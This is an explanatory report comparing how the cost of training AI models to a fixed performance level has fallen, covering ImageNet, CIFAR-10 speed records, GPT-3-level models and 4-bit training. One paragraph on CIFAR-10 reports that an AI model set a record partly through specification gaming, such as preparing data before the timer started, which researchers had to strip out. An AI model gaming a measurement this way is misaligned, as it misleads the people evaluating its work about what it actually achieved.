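# The falling cost of training AI to a fixed performance level, compared with cost trends in biological technology

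## What does it mean to train to a fixed level, and how is the cost measured?

The cost of training an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a given level of performance falls from year to year. A developer matching a 2020 model today needs less computation than its makers did and pays less for each unit of computation. Several biological technologies, most famously DNA sequencing, have also become much cheaper, and people often compare the two fields. Comparing them takes care because "cost" and "the same level of performance" can each mean several things.

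An AI model of this kind is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A training run is one complete execution of this process. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, in which the model takes in billions or trillions of examples, and post-training, which refines it for particular uses. Pre-training uses most of the computing. For the largest models, it lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs).

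Researchers measure the arithmetic in a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total for the run is called the training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips, estimates that OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP (a 2 followed by 21 zeros) to train. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 260,000 times as much. Chip makers advertise the speed of their chips in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

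Researchers define a fixed performance level by either loss or a benchmark score. Loss is a model's average error in predicting data that the developer held back from training, so lower is better. For a language model, it is roughly how badly the model guesses the next word of an unfamiliar text. A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, such as naming the object in each of several thousand photographs. The fixed-level training cost is the money needed, at a given date, to train a model that reaches a stated loss or score.

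Two models with the same loss or benchmark score are not necessarily equally good. Losses can be compared only when they are measured on the same held-out data. Benchmark scores can rise because the test questions were in the training data, which Bengio and colleagues call data contamination. A cheaper new model may also match an old one on the test but perform worse on other tasks. The cost of reaching a fixed level therefore applies only to the specific test used to define that level.

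### Three cost curves

Suppose a laboratory spent $1 million in 2020 to reach 75% on some test, and that in 2023 anyone could reach 75% for $100,000. The cost of training to that fixed level has fallen tenfold. Meanwhile, the laboratory has probably moved on to a much larger model and is spending more than ever. Total spending can rise while the cost of reaching a fixed level falls, though people often quote one trend as if it contradicted the other.

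Frontier training cost is the money spent on the most expensive training runs of a given year, whatever performance level they reach. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The estimated cost has grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0x to 2.9x), doubling about every nine months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the most expensive publicly announced model in the data, at $40 million. If the trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

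Their data stop at the end of 2023, and training costs seem to have grown faster since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, lists growth of 3.5x a year, without a period or an error range, while another Epoch AI page still lists 2.4x. The higher figure is at least consistent with others on the dashboard. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4x a year. As a rough check, Epoch AI's cost estimates rise from $40 million for GPT-4 to $500 million for Grok 4, or about 3x a year. Two hand-picked models are weak evidence of a trend, but 2.4x is probably too low for the years after 2023.

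Developers have reached these sums partly by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, but those totals include more than training runs, so they can't be used to measure frontier training cost.

The remaining curve is the price of running a trained model, which is what a user pays for each answer. According to Epoch AI, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level. A claim that "AI" became a hundred times cheaper in a year may well be about this price and not the cost of training.

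### The cost identity

Three quantities determine what the computing for a training run costs:

**cost = FLOP needed ÷ (peak FLOP per dollar × utilisation)**

The number of FLOP needed to reach a given level depends on the training method and the data. Progress in reducing this number is called compute efficiency, and estimates of its pace differ widely. Hardware price-performance is peak FLOP per dollar, the arithmetic that a dollar's worth of chip time would deliver if the chip always ran at full speed. In practice, chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or for other chips, and utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves.

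*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same identity with a rental price. Its standard chip, Nvidia's H800, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2 an hour, a dollar buys 1,800 seconds of chip time, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak. At 25% utilisation, it buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Here is an invented case with round numbers, in which every term improves over four years:

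| | Start | Four years later | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed for the level | 10²² | 10²¹ | 10x |
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4x |
| Utilisation | 25% | 50% | 2x |
| Cost | $400,000 | $5,000 | 80x |

The three improvements multiply, so gains of 10×, 4× and 2× together reduce the cost by a factor of 80. Utilisation, however, can't exceed 100%, so a developer who starts at 25% can gain at most a factor of four from it. A long-run fall in cost has to come from the other two terms.

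The identity also explains how frontier training can get more expensive while training to any fixed level gets cheaper. Frontier developers benefit from the same hardware improvements, but they increase the number of FLOP they use faster than the price of a FLOP falls.

The dollar cost of a real training run is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu assume utilisation between 15% and 35% for pre-training. Combined with their range of chip rental prices, this makes their highest estimate almost five times their lowest for the same number of FLOP. When the FLOP count is unclear, one can instead multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly rent. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, using ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a total of about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion.

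The measured cost also depends on which price one uses. Cottier and colleagues prefer an amortised cost, which counts only the value the hardware loses during the training run, plus energy. Public cloud rental prices give figures about twice as high on average. Purchase prices are higher still. They estimate that the machines that trained GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, compared with an amortised cost of $40 million for the run. The growth rates are similar, at 2.4x a year for amortised cost and 2.5x for both rental and purchase, so the choice of method should have little effect on the rate if the whole series uses the same one. But if the early cost comes from one method and the late cost from another, a twofold difference between the methods can turn a true fall of 3x a year over four years into an apparent 3.6x.

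Individual entries can also be unreliable. Epoch AI's cost table lists the image model ViT-G/14, from June 2021, at $4,000 for 5.8 × 10²² FLOP, and OpenAI's DALL-E, from five months earlier, at $100,000 for slightly less computation. The ViT-G/14 figures imply about eight times as many FLOP per dollar as the H800 above delivers at its theoretical peak, which is much more likely to reflect an error in the underlying data than a truly low cost.

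### Converting between rates

Authors report the same fall in different ways: as a total ("80 times cheaper"), as an annual factor, as a halving time or as a yearly percentage. If a cost falls F-fold over t years, then:

- annual factor = F^(1/t)
- halving time in years = t × log 2 ÷ log F
- yearly percentage fall = 1 − 1 ÷ annual factor

In the invented example, the cost falls by a factor of 80 (F) over 4 years (t). The annual factor is 80^(1/4), or just under 3, so the cost halves every 7.6 months and falls by about 67% each year.

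Such rates are usually compared with Moore's law, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a doubling of the computing power on chips about every two years, over five decades. The law doesn't cover price, but if a chip's price stays level, the cost of a given computation halves every two years. In a discussion of costs, "faster than Moore's law" means faster than that halving. The hardware term in the invented case, 4x in four years, matches this rate exactly.

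| Annual factor | Halving time | Yearly fall in cost | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 7.3 years | 9% | 2.6-fold |
| 1.41x (Moore's law) | 2 years | 29% | 32-fold |
| 2x | 1 year | 50% | about 1,000-fold |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 67% | about 59,000-fold |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 90% | 10 billion-fold |

Percentages at both ends of this table are easy to misread. Chips that deliver 49% more performance per dollar, Epoch AI's current figure, make a fixed computation 33% cheaper. Going from a 90% yearly fall in cost to a 99% fall raises the factor by which cost falls each year from 10x to 100x.

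An annual factor is also an average between two dates, so it depends on which dates are chosen. Epoch AI notes that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A measurement covering only the flat period would have shown almost no progress.

### What a quoted cost leaves out

Most of the costs above cover only the final training run, which produced the released model. They leave out smaller-scale experiments, failed attempts, generating artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the final runs with each company's total spending on computing for research and development. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024 (roughly $500 million out of $5 billion), 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The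 estimates have wide error bars, and much of the evidence on OpenAI comes from press reports, but the final run is clearly the smaller part at all three companies.

Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, whereas Denain and Wu's shares imply 4 to 10 times the spending on that run. Cottier and colleagues were estimating the compute used to develop one particular model and relied largely on older models such as GPT-3. The company accounts behind Denain and Wu's figures also include basic research and abandoned projects. In addition, experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of spending exceeds their share of FLOP.

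Staff also account for much of the cost. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in depth, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost when equity is included, while energy made up only 2% to 6%. Company accounts also show substantial spending on staff. By Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million on all its staff in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with $142 million on research computing. Even the fuller estimates by Cottier and colleagues omit the cost of acquiring training data and of the data-centre infrastructure around the training cluster.

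If the missing items are a constant share of the total, the cost estimate is too low but its annual rate of change is right. That share is unlikely to stay constant for a fixed performance level. The first team to reach the level had to find out what works, while a team that repeats the result five years later can read much of the answer in published papers. Final-run costs therefore track the price of reproducing a known result with the best current methods. They exclude what the field spent in the meantime on finding those methods.

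Later developers may rely on earlier models even more directly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. MiniMax did this, if Anthropic's account is right. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Distillation does not eliminate the cost of experiments, and Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. But it can make the last step look very cheap. Bengio and colleagues mention a DeepSeek model that its developer reportedly fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs for about $10,000. That sum excludes the cost of pre-training the DeepSeek model, and a developer with no stronger model to learn from would also have to pay to create one.

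## How fast did the cost of training image recognition fall?

Image recognition has the longest record of training cost at a fixed performance level because researchers have used the same test, ImageNet, for over a decade. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, including about 1.28 million for training, that a model must sort into a thousand categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the model's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right answer is among its five best guesses. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet scored higher on ImageNet than any earlier system and became the usual starting point for measuring progress.

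### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. They set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level their own AlexNet run reached. They then trained newer networks from scratch, mostly with public code and its suggested settings, and noted when each first reached the target. They calculated each network's compute by multiplying the number of arithmetic operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them needed to reach the target.

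AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training data, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, reached the same accuracy in 4 passes, with about half as much arithmetic per image. Together, these savings cut the training compute 44-fold. This figure excludes gains from faster chips.

A 44-fold fall over seven years is 1.7x a year, or a halving every 15.4 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report. One of their tables gives the period as six years, which would make the rate 1.9x a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain in seven years.

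The compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell unevenly, and newer networks did not always need less. VGG-11, for example, needed nearly 40% more than AlexNet. The largest reduction so far was 4.3-fold with GoogLeNet in 2014, 11-fold with MobileNet in 2017 and 25-fold with ShuffleNet in 2018.

The result also depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if training had stopped there, the reduction in compute would have been 30-fold, or 1.6x a year. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which the weight adjustments shrink during training, and this alone often made a newer network look two to four times as efficient. They did little to tune the newer networks for a score far below what those networks can reach, so the true reduction may be larger. But the 44-fold figure leaves out the automated search through many candidate networks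 that produced EfficientNet's design.

They found a similar rate at a harder performance level. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a 2015 network with 92.9% top-5 accuracy, fell tenfold in four years, or 1.8x a year. Their stated halving time of 17 months implies a slightly lower rate of 1.6x a year. The compute needed for machine translation fell much faster, 61-fold in three years, so image recognition may not be typical of AI as a whole.

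### The price in dollars

DAWNBench, a Stanford competition, directly measured the dollar cost of training. According to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), the competition opened in November 2017 and required models to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The organisers ranked entries separately by training time and by the cost of renting public cloud machines.

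Hernandez and Brown put the original benchmark cost at $2,323. The later prices below come from Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* page and its April 2018 version. The last column gives the annual factor by which the cost fell from each date to the final record in March 2020.

| Date | Lowest cost | Hardware | Annual factor to March 2020 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | $2,323 | Original benchmark | 12x |
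| January 2018 | $358.22 | Eight Nvidia V100 GPUs | 6.0x |
| April 2018 | $49.30 | Google Cloud TPU | 2.7x |
| September 2018 | $12.60 | Google Cloud TPU | 1.4x |
| March 2020 | $7.43 | One Alibaba Cloud machine | – |

Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 training run to September 2017, but that must be a mistake, because the competition had not yet opened. With the correct date, the cost fell 184-fold in about ten months and then only 1.7-fold over the next eighteen months.

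The early entries were expensive largely because nobody had yet tried hard to reduce their cost. In January 2018, training a ResNet-50 on a rented machine with eight V100s cost $358.22. By April, fast.ai, a small research and teaching group, had done it on the same type of machine for $72.40. Since the chips and the basic network were the same, the fivefold saving must have come mainly from better software and training settings. A team can make that kind of saving only once, so the 12x annual fall reflects the high cost of the first entries more than the normal rate at which training gets cheaper.

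Training time fell much faster than cost. TweakTown, a technology news site, puts the initial training time at about ten days. The record was 31 minutes in April 2018 and 2 minutes 38 seconds in March 2020. In total, training time fell more than 5,000-fold, or about 40-fold a year, while cost fell about 300-fold over the same period. Most of the difference came from using more chips at once.

Alibaba's two entries from March 2020 show the trade-off between cost and speed. Training cost $7.43 on one machine. On sixteen machines of the same type, it took 2 minutes 38 seconds and cost $14.42. If the hourly price per machine was the same, the single machine needed about 22 minutes, so using sixteen machines cut the time to about an eighth for about twice the cost.

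Larger clusters could be even more wasteful. *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (2019) reports training ResNet-50 in 74.7 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, or about 42 GPU-hours. Two months later, Huawei Cloud took 163 seconds on 128 GPUs, or less than 6 GPU-hours. The accuracy targets and chips may have differed somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain a sevenfold gap.

The dollar figures also depend on the rental rate each entrant paid. Nvidia (2018) reported that fast.ai set a speed record in August on sixteen Amazon machines for $40. DAWNBench lists that run at 18 minutes, which would have cost about $118 at the hourly price implied by fast.ai's April entry. The team presumably rented at a discount.

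*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a Stanford survey of AI, took its ImageNet training-cost series from DAWNBench, so the series is not independent evidence of the fall. DAWNBench stopped accepting entries on 27 March 2020, and both Stanford DAWN and the AI Index pointed readers to its successor, MLPerf.

MLPerf Training measures training time and does not rank entries by price. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), the ResNet-50 test in the first version, v0.5, measured the minutes needed to reach 74.9% top-1 accuracy. Nvidia's entry on a single DGX-1 machine took 134.6 minutes. Later results could be faster because of better chips, better software or more chips, so the annual fall in cost cannot be calculated from the times without the number of machines and their rental price. The benchmark is still running. Nvidia describes version 5.1 as having seven tests, including computer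 vision, but most of the others cover newer uses such as language models and image generation.

### A trend fitted to 124 models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, took a different approach. They retrained nothing. Instead, they collected the published accuracy and estimated training compute of 124 ImageNet models and fitted an equation to them:

**top-1 accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)**

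- C = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × log(compute)
- D = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × log(number of training images)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the equation multiplies the two terms, a model short of either compute or data scores badly however much it has of the other. The coefficient a₃ measures how much more compute helps, and a₂ measures how much a later date helps when compute stays the same. The halving time is the number of years of better methods that are worth as much as a doubling of compute:

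**halving time = log 2 × a₃ ÷ a₂**

Their best estimates, 0.154 for a₃ and 0.159 for a₂, imply that the compute needed halved about every eight months. When they refitted the equation to many resampled versions of the data, the halving time averaged 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.4 to 10. The equation assumes a constant rate, and they warn that the data are too limited to show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

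Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their estimated halving time is shorter than OpenAI's 16 months. One is that AlexNet's level is easy to reach by later standards. Early methods can reach an easy target with enough compute, so the saving from better methods looks small, but they may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. The estimated halving time was 7.7 months at a top-1 score of 60%, 5.4 months at 84% and 0.67 months at 88%. The last figure would mean that the compute needed fell about 250,000-fold a year. Actual training costs did not fall that fast, and the figure mainly shows that the comparison is unreliable near the best scores of the day.

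But this probably explains little of the gap between the two studies. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was around 63%, and at 60% Erdil and Besiroglu still get a halving time half as long as Hernandez and Brown's. Hernandez and Brown also found nearly the same rate for AlexNet's level of accuracy as for ResNet-50's.

The other reason is that chip makers' software libraries improved over these years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that retraining old networks with modern libraries hides some of the progress. But a faster library mostly raises utilisation, which doesn't affect Hernandez and Brown's results because they counted only operations.

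The disagreement may not need much explaining in any case, since 16 months lies well inside the newer study's interval.

### CIFAR-10 speed records

CIFAR-10 is a much smaller test, with 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. DAWNBench set a target of 94% accuracy, and people still compete to reach it as quickly as possible.

Prices in the competition fell even faster than for ImageNet. On the same type of Amazon machine with one V100 GPU, the cost fell nearly 60-fold in ten months, from $3.46 in January 2018 to $0.29 in April and $0.06 in November. By May 2019, the record was $0.02 on another company's cloud. The dollar cost thus fell roughly 50-fold a year from January 2018, though rounding to the nearest cent makes this rate imprecise.

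Time records were again a poor guide to cost. The final DAWNBench winner took 10 seconds on eight V100s, which Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, converts to about 32 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a later chip. The winner had adapted a method by David Page that needs only about 10.4 seconds on an A100, so the winning entry was faster but used about three times as much chip time. *ResNet9*, a blog post by the GPU rental company Lambda, reports that a second GPU gave no speed-up in its tests because communication between the chips cancelled the gain.

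Later competitors have mostly used a single A100, which removes the effect of using more or newer chips. The record fell from Page's 10.4 seconds in 2019 to 6.3 seconds in 2023 and to Jordan's 3.29 seconds in April 2024. Jordan's largest gain came from calculating the first layer's weights from the training images and keeping them fixed throughout training, which cut the time from 18.3 to 8.0 seconds. A later version of Jordan's code, in *cifar10-airbench*, takes 2.59 seconds.

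An AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, set the fastest recent time of 1.83 seconds in 2026. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum gave Fable the previous record method, by Hiverge, which took 1.98 seconds. Fable shortened the time by training on shrunken images first. It also used tricks that made the run look faster than it was, such as preparing data before the clock started, which Fulcrum's researchers had to remove before grading the result.

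Training time fell from 10.4 to 1.83 seconds in about seven years, which is only 1.3x a year. This rate measures chip time, so it includes gains from better utilisation as well as compute efficiency. For compute alone, Jordan reports that the best CIFAR-10 method of 2011 used 26 times as many FLOP as his 2024 method and reached only 80.5%. That implies a fall of at least 1.3x a year, since the older method would have needed far more compute to reach 94%, if it could get there at all.

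The competition rules make the records look slightly better than they are. The recorded times exclude several minutes of one-off code preparation. Jordan's method also reaches 94% only by averaging its predictions over six slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each test image. Without this it scores 93.2%, so part of the saving in training is offset by extra computation each time someone uses the model.

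### The rates side by side

| Fixed level | Period | What fell | Annual factor | Still maintained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet level, Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Compute | 1.7x | No, single study |
| ImageNet models, Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012 to about 2022 | Compute | 2.5x (1.4x to 10x) | No, single study |
| ImageNet 93% top-5, DAWNBench | Nov 2017–Mar 2020 | Dollars | 12x | No, closed in 2020 |
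| The same, after the first rush | Sep 2018–Mar 2020 | Dollars | 1.4x | No, closed in 2020 |
| CIFAR-10 94%, DAWNBench | Jan 2018–May 2019 | Dollars | About 50x | No, closed in 2020 |
| CIFAR-10 94%, one A100 | 2019–2026 | Chip time | 1.3x | Yes, informally |

The double-digit rates are a poor basis for a long-run trend because they all come from short contests that began with untuned entries, though they are good evidence of how much money an untuned training run can waste. For the 2010s, it seems safer to start from the compute savings and account for hardware gains separately. If the price of computation fell at the pace of Moore's law, Hernandez and Brown's 1.7x annual saving in compute becomes about 2.4x a year in dollars, and Erdil and Besiroglu's 2.5x becomes about 3.6x.

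## How much cheaper has a GPT-3-level model become?

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. Training it probably cost between $4 million and $12 million. In 2026 a research group in Austria trained a model with similar scores on several standard tests for $4,600 to $10,700. These figures imply that the cost has fallen by a factor of about three a year. That rate is uncertain, mainly because the newer model does much worse than GPT-3 on some other tests and so may not be as good overall.

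### What GPT-3 cost

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe a model with 175 billion parameters, which is another word for weights. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. A standard rule of thumb turns these two numbers into training compute:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

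For each token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work to calculate how the parameters should change. At about six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. GPT-3's total is nearly 160 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-2.

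The best-known estimate of the cost of training GPT-3 is $4.6 million, which Lambda published on 3 June 2020. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li assumed that an Nvidia V100, the chip OpenAI used, performs 28 × 10¹² FLOP/s and rents for $1.50 an hour. Training would then take a single V100 355 years and cost just under $4.7 million.

Li calls 28 × 10¹² FLOP/s the V100's theoretical speed, but by Li's own figures the chip peaks at 112 × 10¹² FLOP/s when it uses its special circuits for multiplying matrices. The estimate therefore amounts to 25% utilisation, which is plausible for 2020. The rental price is more optimistic, because it was the lowest rate Li could find for a three-year reservation, and a customer who wanted the chips for only a few months would have paid more.

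A later estimate puts the final run at $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million. Both estimates use the same training compute, so they differ only in the price of a FLOP. Li's assumptions imply about 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar, compared with about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ for the later estimate. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments raises the later estimate to $49 million ($15 million to $130 million). The later prices below cover only a final run, so they are not comparable with this total.

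### The same model on newer chips

A team at Meta AI was the first to copy GPT-3 deliberately and publish the result. Its model, OPT-175B, has the same number of parameters and came out on 3 May 2022, according to the model card in *OPT* (2022). The final run cost an estimated $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). This is a sevenfold fall from $12 million two years earlier, or 2.7x a year. With experiments included, the estimated cost fell from $49 million to $6 million, a similar rate.

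Most of this saving came from hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which has a peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s, compared with the 125 × 10¹² usually quoted for the V100. In 2022 the two chips rented for similar prices on Google's cloud. The A100 also has up to 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 for the V100. GPT-3's parameters alone fill 700 gigabytes at full precision, so a developer has to split the model across many chips. Larger memories reduce the number of chips needed and the traffic between them. Free software for splitting models had also improved.

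The sevenfold figure is still uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knows what GPT-3's chips cost. The fall would be 3-fold at the low end of the $5 million to $33 million range and 19-fold at the high end.

### Chinchilla scaling

OPT-175B copied GPT-3's proportions, and these turned out to be wasteful. Brown and colleagues had followed an earlier analysis that favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a new analysis, usually called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it. From many smaller training runs, they fitted an equation for a model's loss:

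**loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other. The best split between parameters and tokens is the one where shifting compute toward either would raise the total loss.

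Here is what the equation gives for GPT-3 and for two cheaper recipes:

| Recipe | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Cheapest match | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 0.14 | 0.17 | 2.00 | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| MosaicML's recipe | 30 billion | 610 billion | 0.11 | 0.21 | 2.01 | 1.10 × 10²³ |

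GPT-3's limited training text added about four times as much to its loss as its limited size did. A model a twelfth as large, trained on four times as much text, should reach the same loss with a third of the compute.

DeepMind compared Chinchilla directly with its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and took 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Chinchilla has only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, which took nearly the same compute, 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla did much better in loss and on practical tasks.

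MosaicML, a company that sold training services, put a price on this discovery in September 2022. Venigalla and Li, in *Mosaic LLMs*, announced that "GPT-3 quality" now cost about $450,000. They used the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gave the 30-billion-parameter recipe in the table. By their calculation, it needs 65% less compute than GPT-3 and reaches a slightly lower loss, 2.071 against 2.078. (Their losses are higher than those in the table, presumably because they used somewhat different constants, and with the constants above the recipe falls very slightly short of GPT-3.)

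The $450,000 is a projection. Venigalla and Li had measured how fast their system trained such a model on 256 A100s, but they had not finished training one, and by "quality" they meant the loss the equation predicted. As supporting evidence, they cited AlexaLM-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model trained according to the same advice, which outperformed GPT-3. MosaicML released a 30-billion-parameter model, MPT-30B, in 2023, but the $450,000 is the projected cost of the 2022 recipe, not the cost of that model.

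MosaicML's price is about a tenth of Li's $4.6 million. The better balance between parameters and text accounts for a factor of 2.9 of the drop, and cheaper FLOP for a factor of 3.6.

### CloverLM

Schultheis, Vlassis and colleagues (2026) claim the lowest cost to date in the model card for *CloverLM*. They trained the 4.06-billion-parameter model on 309 billion tokens, using one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips for about eight days. They estimate the cost at $4,600 to $10,700, depending on whether one rents spare capacity that the provider can take back or pays the full on-demand price. Their conference abstract, *Speedrunning GPT3*, gives a range of $5,600 to $10,000 for about 1,600 chip-hours. Both ranges cover only the main training run.

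The code is open, and IST-DASLab's *CloverLM* page gives the exact training command and a link to the 610 gigabytes of prepared text, so other groups can check the claim by paying to repeat the training run.

By the rule of six, training CloverLM took about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 42 times fewer than GPT-3. Almost all of the reduction comes from the model's size, since CloverLM has 43 times fewer parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on nearly the same number of tokens.

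The Chinchilla scaling work by Hoffmann and colleagues accounts for only a factor of 3 in the 42-fold reduction in compute. By their equation, matching GPT-3 takes at least 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, and CloverLM used a fourteenth of that. For a model of CloverLM's size and data, the equation predicts a loss of 2.16, clearly worse than GPT-3's 2.00. The remaining factor of 14 may come from better text and better training methods since 2022, or CloverLM may not be as good as GPT-3.

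The first explanation has some merit. Schultheis and colleagues used ClimbMix, a mixture of web text and other sources in proportions its makers tuned for good results, whereas GPT-3 learned mostly from filtered web pages. They also adopted several network design changes that became common after 2020. They claim to have combined known parts well, without any technical novelty.

The rest of the fall in cost comes from cheaper FLOP. At the reported throughput, each B300 sustained about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly 45 times what Li assumed for a V100. A B300 also rents for more, about $3 to $7 an hour instead of $1.50, so a dollar bought 10 to 24 times as many FLOP as in Li's estimate. Multiplying this by 42 gives a total fall of 430-fold to 1,000-fold.

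### How 4-bit training works

CloverLM's FLOP are cheap partly because they are less precise. A chip can do more arithmetic per second, and fetch more numbers from memory, when each number uses fewer bits. Developers have usually trained language models with 16 bits per number, and more recently with 8. CloverLM used NVFP4, a 4-bit format that Nvidia built into its Blackwell chips.

Four bits can represent only sixteen values. One bit gives the sign, and the other three give one of eight sizes, which Nvidia lists as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. These values alone would be far too coarse, so the format divides the numbers into blocks. According to Nvidia, the sixteen numbers in each block share a scaling factor. This factor takes 8 bits, so the format needs about 4.5 bits per number.

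Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. With a scaling factor of 0.005, the chip can store it exactly, as 6. A neighbouring 0.011 becomes 2.2, which the chip rounds to 2, the nearest available value, and later reads as 0.010.

Rounding errors do the most harm when the chips calculate how to adjust the weights. If 2.2 always becomes 2, the error pushes the weights the same way every time, and it could build up over the 590,000 steps of CloverLM's training. Earlier 4-bit methods therefore rounded up or down at random, turning 2.2 into 2 with a probability of 80% and into 3 with a probability of 20%. This gives the right answer on average but makes each number less accurate.

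The method behind CloverLM, described in *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026), reduces this side effect. It first mixes the numbers in each group of 128 with a random rotation and rounds them to the nearest value. It then corrects the remaining bias by randomly rounding the 8-bit scaling factors instead of the 4-bit numbers. The errors still average out, but their mean square is less than half of what randomly rounding the 4-bit numbers gives.

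Nvidia had already shown in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) that 4-bit training could work on a large scale. But Panferov and colleagues note that existing 4-bit methods still lost noticeable accuracy compared with 8-bit and 16-bit training. Their own tests went up to 1.9 billion parameters and 38 billion tokens, so training CloverLM also tested whether the improved method would still work over a run eight times as long.

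The four-bit training software runs up to 4.2 times as fast as 16-bit training. The gain over a whole run is probably smaller, because CloverLM keeps some parts of the network in 16 bits. Four-bit arithmetic therefore probably cut the price of a FLOP by a factor of less than four, and newer chips and better utilisation account for the rest of the drop.

### Is CloverLM really at GPT-3's level?

Schultheis and colleagues compare CloverLM with both older models. The scores are zero-shot except on MMLU, meaning the model answers without first seeing any solved examples. All figures are percentages.

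| Test | CloverLM | OPT-175B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, plain scoring | 46.3 | 41.2 | – |
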